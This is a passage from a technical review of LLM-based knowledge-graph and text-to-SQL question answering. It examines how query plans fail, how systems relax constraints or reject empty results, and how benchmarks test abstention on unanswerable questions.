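Shi and colleagues examined the failures of Think-on-Graph and PoG and found that the answer was missing from the retrieved entities in 83.4 per cent of cases on WebQSP, 85.3 on GrailQA and 90.1 on CWQ. This suggests that constraints may not be the main problem, since a constraint can't select the right candidate if the search never finds it. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports similar figures for its own system, with the correct answer missing from the retrieved chains in 84.1 per cent of wrong predictions on WebQSP and 86.1 on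 CWQ.

These figures don't distinguish a poor search from a mismatched plan, because either can leave the answer out. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the question is what is "considered modern" in the country whose national anthem is "Bilady, Bilady, Bilady". The expected answer is Modern Standard Arabic. PoG planned to find the country and then research what "modern" means for countries, and it answered "Egypt". It never retrieved the language, but a better search wouldn't have helped, because the plan had no step for finding a language. The same is true of PARoG's search for films that Ron Howard directed.

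Omitted constraints, however, rarely show up in these figures. Dropping a condition joined by "and" leaves the correct answer among the results, so any resulting failure belongs to the remaining 10 to 17 per cent. If the system happens to name the right candidate, the omission isn't counted as a failure.

Shi and colleagues report more direct evidence about the search. PoG discarded the correct path too early for 38.8 per cent of questions, and PARoG for 19.5 per cent. But the plan also affects this rate. In the Nijmegen example, both plans match the question, but only one makes the system choose among countries before it looks at the airports.

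Comparing plans with reference queries separates the causes better. In *Reward on Path*, Gao and colleagues did this for every question on which their system had an F1 below 1. For 42.4 per cent of these questions on WebQSP and 48.5 per cent on CWQ, none of the generated paths matched the reference path. In the other cases, the system had the reference path but the answering model still failed to give the right answers. Some of the paths counted as errors may be valid alternatives, so the true share of bad plans could be lower.

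In *STEM* (2026), planning accounts for even fewer of the wrong answers, most of which came from later stages. On WebQSP, 8.67 per cent of questions had a correct plan but a wrong answer, and 5.91 per cent had a wrong plan but a correct answer. About 9.65 per cent of all answers were wrong, so the plan and the answer were both wrong for only about 1 per cent of questions.

The same figures imply that about six in seven of the wrong plans still led to a right answer, almost always because the model remembered it. An analysis of only the wrong answers can show where to improve a system's score, but it misses these plans and so underestimates how often the system's plans fail to match the question.

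### Constraints that are met, violated or unknown

A strict query treats a constraint as unmet when the fact needed to check it is missing from the graph. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) instead allows three results for each constraint: satisfied, violated or unknown. Another system proposes the answers, and the check removes only those that violate a constraint. The rules assume that every fact in the graph is true but that some may be missing.

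| Constraint | Satisfied | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type: is a compound | The graph gives this type | The graph doesn't give this type | Never |
| Relation: treats disease D | The graph contains the fact | Never | The fact is missing |
| Exclusion: doesn't cause side effect S | Never | The graph says that it causes S | The graph doesn't say so |

Each remaining candidate gets a support score, which is the share of the type and relation constraints that it satisfies.

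Kitzelmann tested the method on Hetionet, a biomedical graph, with two kinds of question. Precision rose only from 0.66 to 0.70 for "Which compounds treat disease D?" It rose from 0.17 to 0.62 for "Which compounds treat disease D but do not cause side effect S?", because excluding compounds that cause S removed many wrong candidates.

The first result is weak because a relation constraint can never reject anything. In the film example, the graph lists Weber as German. The check searches only for a statement that he is Portuguese, doesn't find one, and returns "unknown", so Weber stays in the answer. Rejecting him would require a rule that a person has only one nationality, which is false for many people. The support score can still rank Weber below Lima.

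Exclusions have the opposite weakness. A compound that causes the side effect stays in the answer if the graph lacks that fact, and a user might therefore assume it is safe. When Kitzelmann removed 10 per cent of the relevant facts, precision on the second kind of question fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Several results follow from the experiment's design. Kitzelmann built the candidate lists by taking the correct answers from the graph and adding wrong ones, so no language model proposed any of them. Every list contained all the correct answers, and the check never removed one, so recall was 1.0. The correct answers also had perfect support on the full graph, because the check looked up the same facts that defined them as correct. After the removal, their support fell to 0.95, as expected if a tenth of them lost one of two satisfied constraints. The constraints came with the question templates,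 so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can extract them from an ordinary question.

### Turning the question into constraints

In CCoR, the model writes the sub-question, decides where it applies, chooses the relations and the target value, and judges whether the chain is correct. The graph determines which candidates satisfy the resulting query, but nothing outside the model checks that the query expresses the condition in the question.

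*InteracSPARQL* (2025) suggests that working out which entities, relations and conditions a question calls for is harder than writing the query. In one test, a model wrote nearly perfect SPARQL from a plain-language explanation of the reference query, which already specified all of these. Given only the question, it made many more mistakes. The most common were wrong entities, in 71 cases, and wrong relations, in 55. Another 10 queries didn't fit the question in some more general way.

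A system that depends on a list of constraints can fail badly when the list is wrong. Wang and colleagues built a system that relaxes and tightens its queries, and found that its F1 scores on individual questions clustered near 0 and 1. They attribute the low scores to lists that missed critical constraints. If a model supplies the reference answers for their search, the model's memory also influences which constraints the search keeps.

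Models can also add conditions. In an example from *Code-on-Graph* (2026), a system looking for the shared home venue of two Houston teams reached Lakewood Church Central Campus, then added a step to check that it was a sports facility. It gave a wrong answer after eight steps.

Checking a query against the graph's own rules doesn't solve the problem. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested checks based on ontologies, which describe the kinds of things in a graph and how they can be related. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered questions about the protein database UniProt. The check based on the published ontology flagged 18.9 per cent of the wrong answers and 16.8 per cent of the right ones, so a flag was little evidence of an error. Retrying queries that returned nothing would have caught only 2.5 per cent of the wrong answers.

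Orzechowski and colleagues also made 245 changes to the meaning of correct queries, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checks based on five ontologies caught none of the changes. One ontology was the published one, one was derived from the data, and a model wrote the other three from a summary with the names hidden. A model that read the question caught all 41 of the changes it judged. But on real answers, retries based on such a judge's objections made more answers wrong than they corrected.

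Two annotators then examined 64 real wrong answers that had passed every ontology check. They agreed on the kind of error in 41 cases, and in 34 of these the query had followed the wrong path through the graph or used the wrong filter or scope. An invented example in the paper shows why the checks miss such errors. For "Who founded Dublin?", a query returns the people born in Dublin. Dublin is a place and the results are people, so the query breaks no rule of the ontology.

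## When the correct plan returns no result

A plan can match the question and still return nothing, because the source may lack a fact that the plan needs. Suppose the film graph loses one triple, (Lima, nationality, Portugal). The answer to "Which Portuguese directors made a film released after 2010 that won the Dove Prize?" is still Lima, but the correct query no longer finds anyone. Every query that leaves out one condition still returns a name:

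| Conditions kept | Result |
|---|---|
| Prize, date, nationality | Nothing |
| Prize, date | Lima, Weber |
| Prize, nationality | Costa |
| Date, nationality | Sousa |

On the complete graph, Lima appeared in all of these results. With the fact missing, Lima appears only if the query drops the one condition that depends on it. The other two shorter queries each return a single wrong director, which may look more convincing than the mixed result of Lima and Weber.

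A non-empty result is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a match. An empty result doesn't indicate its cause either. If Lima were Spanish and the graph had no record of it, the same query would also return nothing, and "none" would be the right answer.

### Keeping whichever query returns something

Many systems treat an empty result as a mistake to correct. *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea while SQL was being generated. Neural networks at the time wrote a query piece by piece and kept several candidates. Execution-guided decoding runs the unfinished candidates and discards any that cause an error. It also discards those that return nothing, on the assumption that every question has an answer. *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (2019) adopted the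 same rule.

One of their examples asks for the affiliation of a high school in Issaquah founded before 1965. The network's first query required the affiliation to be "high school", so it returned nothing. The method went back and chose the correct query, which had only the place and the date. In this case the method discarded a condition that the network should never have added, but it would also discard a condition that the question does contain if the data for it were missing.

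On WikiSQL, a set of questions about single tables from Wikipedia, the method raised one network's execution accuracy from 78.4 to 83.8 per cent. The share of queries with execution errors fell from 10.70 to 0.01 per cent, so about half of the failures became correct queries and the rest became wrong queries that ran. Among queries that ran, the share that were right fell from 87.8 to 83.8 per cent, assuming that no failing query had counted as correct. Users got more right answers, but a successful run became weaker evidence that an answer was right. With another network on ATIS, a set of more complex questions about flights, errors fell by 4.2 points and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

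Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, use a similar rule for conversations about Wikidata. DeepSeek-V3 drafts the core of a query with ordinary names for the entities and relations. A calibration step then works as follows:

1. It repairs the brackets.
2. It looks up the entities and relations in the graph that are most similar to the names in the draft.
3. It builds variants of the query from these, including some with a relation reversed.
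4. It runs the variants in turn and keeps the first that returns something.

Reversing a relation can repair a bad draft, but it is risky if the right answer is "none". In the earlier remake example, no film is a remake of Film C, so the correct query for its remakes returns nothing. The reversed query returns Film B, the film that Film C remade, and the rule would select it.

Calibration can change a query substantially. In one of the paper's cases, the draft query looked for metabolic processes that involve a certain enzyme, while the calibrated query looks for the taxon, or biological group, in which the enzyme occurs. The paper presents this as a refinement, but unless the draft had badly misread the question, the calibrated query answers a different question.

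The SEAL paper acknowledges that calibration may change queries whose correct result is empty. In a later step, a language model checks whether the query fits the question, but the system tries to correct any query that fails this check or returns nothing. The system also saves a query as a template for later use only if it returned a result, so a correct query with an empty result never becomes an example.

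Without calibration, SEAL's overall score on the conversational benchmark SPICE fell from 64.1 to 59.9. Calibration also repairs brackets and finds the right entities, so the rule about empty results may account for only part of the difference.

How much an empty result should count against a plan depends on how many of the questions have no answer in the source. Suppose that 60 of a system's 100 plans are correct, and that 4 of the 40 wrong ones return nothing. If every question has an answer in the source, all the correct plans return something, so the only empty results are the 4 from wrong plans. Now suppose that a third of the questions have no answer in the source and that the system plans equally well for them. Then 20 correct plans also return nothing, so 20 of the 24 empty results, or 83 per cent, come from correct plans. A rule that rejects every plan with an empty result may work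 well on an ordinary benchmark, but most of the plans it rejected here would be correct.

### Dropping constraints until the query succeeds

Other systems keep the main plan and drop constraints, which database researchers call relaxation. According to *Counting Still Counts* (2025), relaxation is meant to recover answers when an exact match finds few or none because the graph is incomplete. The order in which constraints are dropped matters, as the film table shows. A system for small firms in *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026) first removes type restrictions and allows approximate keyword matches. If it still finds nothing, it searches the graph broadly.

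In *RouterKGQA*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a small model, such as Llama 3.1 8B (2024), to write a relation path and a separate list of constraints. If the path leads nowhere, GPT-4o-mini repairs it. The system then runs the path and the constraints as one SPARQL query. If the query fails, the system drops text constraints first, then constraints on numbers and dates, and finally those that name an entity. Yuan and colleagues drop constraints because the model may have written a wrong one and because the graph may lack facts.

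On the film graph without Lima's nationality, the path awarded_to → directed_by works, but the full query returns nothing. The system drops numeric constraints before entity constraints, so it drops the date and keeps Portugal. The query then returns Costa, and the system stops. The graph contains the release year of Costa's winning film, 2008, so the system could have checked the date. It dropped that constraint because Lima's nationality was missing.

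The order does reflect how much each type of constraint matters on average. On CWQ, without the repair step, removing constraints from every plan had these effects:

| Constraints removed | At least one correct answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 82.1 |
| Text | 88.0% | 80.7 |
| Numbers and dates | 88.7% | 71.2 |
| Entities | 87.2% | 58.3 |
| All | 88.3% | 46.6 |

The middle column hardly changes, so a benchmark that requires only one correct answer would miss nearly all the damage. With the repair step, RouterKGQA reached an F1 of 86.4 on WebQSP and 83.8 on CWQ, which is 4.3 and 2.8 points above the best earlier system in the comparison. These gains come from the whole system, and Yuan and colleagues don't test relaxation separately or count the answers that broke a dropped constraint. They concede that relaxation may return broader answer sets than desired, but in the film example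 it returns only a wrong answer.

One test measured how well the plans fit the questions. A language model turned each plan for CWQ back into a question, then split both this and the original question into parts. The parts were identical for 34.7 per cent of RouterKGQA's plans and 10.8 per cent of GCR's. These figures depend on the model's reconstruction, but they suggest that many plans differed from the original question in some way.

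UniQGen, the system by Wang, Jedema and colleagues that relaxes and then tightens its queries, has no fixed order for dropping constraints. It compares each query's result with a set of reference answers, A, which normally comes from a language model. For a query Q on a graph G, the paper defines two goals:

- Q is complete if A ⊆ Q(G), so that it finds every reference answer.
- Q is sound if Q(G) ⊆ A, so that it finds nothing else.

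Before the search, UniQGen deletes any constraint that has no matches in the graph. If the graph listed nobody as Portuguese, the nationality would disappear at this stage. During relaxation, it scores the removal of a constraint c by

α(1 − u) + (1 − α)p

where u is the number of matches for c divided by the number for the most common constraint, p is a rating of the current query's answers, and α sets the balance between the two. Removals with higher scores get priority, so a constraint with few matches tends to go before one with many.

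If the model's answer from memory is Lima, the search can drop the nationality constraint and return both Lima and Weber. If the model's answer is Costa, which is wrong, the search can drop the date constraint and return only Costa. This second query counts as both complete and sound, although it doesn't match the question.

The paper describes a similar failure for the question "Which cities in the USA have hosted the Olympics in February?" Given the correct reference answers, UniQGen produces a query for the Winter Olympics. If the model wrongly adds Los Angeles, which hosted the Summer Olympics, to those answers, a query limited to the winter games can't cover them all, so the system has to relax or drop that condition.

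With GPT-4o (2024), UniQGen reached an F1 of 80.3 on GraphQuestions and 87.4 on GrailQA, compared with 61.0 and 83.3 for Pangu, an earlier system trained on each benchmark. The two systems scored about the same on WebQSP. UniQGen's figures use the better of two queries for each question, and the broader query alone scored 77.3 and 86.3. In a test on 100 GraphQuestions questions, using the benchmark's answers as the reference set raised F1 from 80.4 to 83.5. There is no count for either UniQGen or RouterKGQA of how many answers broke a dropped constraint.

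### Tests with unanswerable questions

The usual graph benchmarks contain only questions that have answers, so a system never loses points there for always returning a result. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) created GrailQAbility in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* to test systems on questions without answers as well. They deleted parts of Freebase until 33 per cent of 50,507 questions from GrailQA had no answer.

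Some deletions remove a relation, type or entity that the correct query must include, so no valid query remains. Others remove only facts, or entities on the path to the answer. In those cases the correct query stays the same but returns nothing, as in the film example. A system should then give the query with "no answer", and *RetinaQA* (2024) defines the task this way.

Patidar and colleagues tested three systems, first trained only on answerable questions and then on both answerable and unanswerable ones. The share of unanswerable questions that each system answered anyway is calculated from a score that gives credit only for returning no answer.

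| System | Answered anyway, first training | Answered anyway, both kinds | F1 on answerable questions, first training | F1 on answerable questions, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 60% | 14% | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| ReTraCk | 33% | 17% | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| TIARA | 41% | 13% | 82.8 | 81.0 |

Patidar and colleagues also made the systems abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. Together with the second kind of training, this reduced the share that the systems answered anyway to 9 per cent for TIARA and 10 per cent for RnG-KBQA. But abstaining also lowered their F1 on answerable questions by about seven points, to 76.0 and 70.8 respectively.

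The difference in the first column comes partly from how each system handles a failed query. ReTraCk returns nothing, while RnG-KBQA falls back on its highest-ranked path or on a similar query from its training data, much as the selection rules above do.

The systems also replaced deleted relations with similar ones. One question was which football leagues share a league system with the Highland Football League. With the league system relation deleted, a model searched for leagues that play the same sport. It returned 152 leagues, while the original question had seven answers. For a question about which power plug standards can handle more than 50 Hz, ReTraCk used the rated voltage instead of the frequency.

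Even a correct "no answer" could come from a wrong plan. Among the questions that had lost a fact, ReTraCk returned no answer for 71.7 per cent after the second kind of training, but wrote the correct query for only 10.8 per cent. Its decoder follows paths that exist in the data, so it can't write a query whose path is broken. TIARA, whose decoder enforces only the syntax of the query language, returned no answer for 90.9 per cent of these questions and wrote the correct query for 63.7 per cent. Requiring plans to follow existing paths can thus prevent a system from writing the plan that matches the question.

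In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 unanswerable questions about a cancer database with the help of GPT-4o, ten in each of eight categories. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) had to write an SQL query or reply that the question was unanswerable. It recognised 37 per cent of the questions as unanswerable when the prompt contained only rules for abstaining, and almost 80 per cent when the prompt also included examples of answerable and unanswerable questions.

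The model's results were right for about 60 per cent of 99 answerable questions, with or without the examples of unanswerable ones. But the examples came from the same set of 80 questions as the one being tested, excluding that question itself, so the model had seen questions very similar to those it had to recognise. Unanswerable questions from real users may be harder to recognise.

Accuracy was nearly perfect when the database lacked a whole column, but never exceeded 50 per cent when it lacked a value. One question of the second kind asks for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues". The model was given only the structure of the database, which doesn't show which tissues are listed. Querying for Martian cancer tissues would therefore be a reasonable plan, and the empty result would be informative. Saxer and colleagues count that query as a failure, whereas it would earn credit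 under GrailQAbility. Abstention scores therefore depend on whether the benchmark accepts a correct query with an empty result.

Saxer and colleagues also let the model correct queries that caused database errors, with up to three attempts. This removed the errors but increased the number of incorrect results.

*LatentRefusal* (2026) uses signals from inside the model to decide, before any SQL is written, whether to refuse. The paper argues that prompt-based refusal is sensitive to the prompt's wording and can fail just when the model is making things up. A check before the query can detect that the database has no suitable column, but without a query result it can't show that a particular fact is missing.

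Newer models still answer too readily. *ABISS* (2026) tested ten models on 2,871 ambiguous and unanswerable questions based on BIRD and 2,984 based on Spider. The models often failed to recognise that a question was ambiguous, and answering without asking the user hurt their performance most.

### What to return instead

If the correct query returns no result, a system can abstain, return the result of a weaker query, or let the model supply the missing information from memory.

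The wording of an abstention affects whether it is true and useful. On the graph without Lima's nationality, "no director qualifies" is false, but "the graph doesn't include Lima's nationality" is true and lets the user know what to look up. *PassiveQA* (2026) moves towards the second kind of reply by distinguishing a topic that is absent from the source from one that is present but lacks the required information. To give this kind of reason in the film example, a system would have to run the query without the nationality condition and check what the graph contains about each candidate.

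Abstaining too often is a problem, but a system that rarely abstains can still give unreliable answers. *KG-Guard* (2026) found that when the facts retrieved from the graph included a correct answer, systems abstained in only 1 to 11 per cent of cases, yet 38 to 47 per cent of their other responses contained hallucinations.

*Never the Number* (2026) goes further and restricts users to a fixed pool of questions, each with its own SQL query that people can check in advance. This prevents a mismatched plan once the user has confirmed the question, but users can't ask anything outside the pool. A query in the pool can still return nothing if the data are incomplete.

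Returning a weaker query's result can be useful if the system names the condition it dropped. A user who reads "Costa, ignoring the release date" can see that the reply doesn't answer the question. "Lima and Weber, nationality not checked" is more helpful because it includes the right answer. Better still, the system could report that Weber is listed as German and that Lima's nationality is unknown, the status Kitzelmann gives to missing relations. RouterKGQA and SEAL return the result of the query that worked, and their procedures include no step that tells the user what changed.

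The missing fact may be in the model's memory. CCoR and PARoG both fall back on memory when the graph doesn't provide an answer, but the user then can't confirm that answer from the source. A system could instead ask the model only for Lima's nationality, keep the other two conditions in the query, and mark the nationality as coming from memory. The user would then need to verify only that fact.
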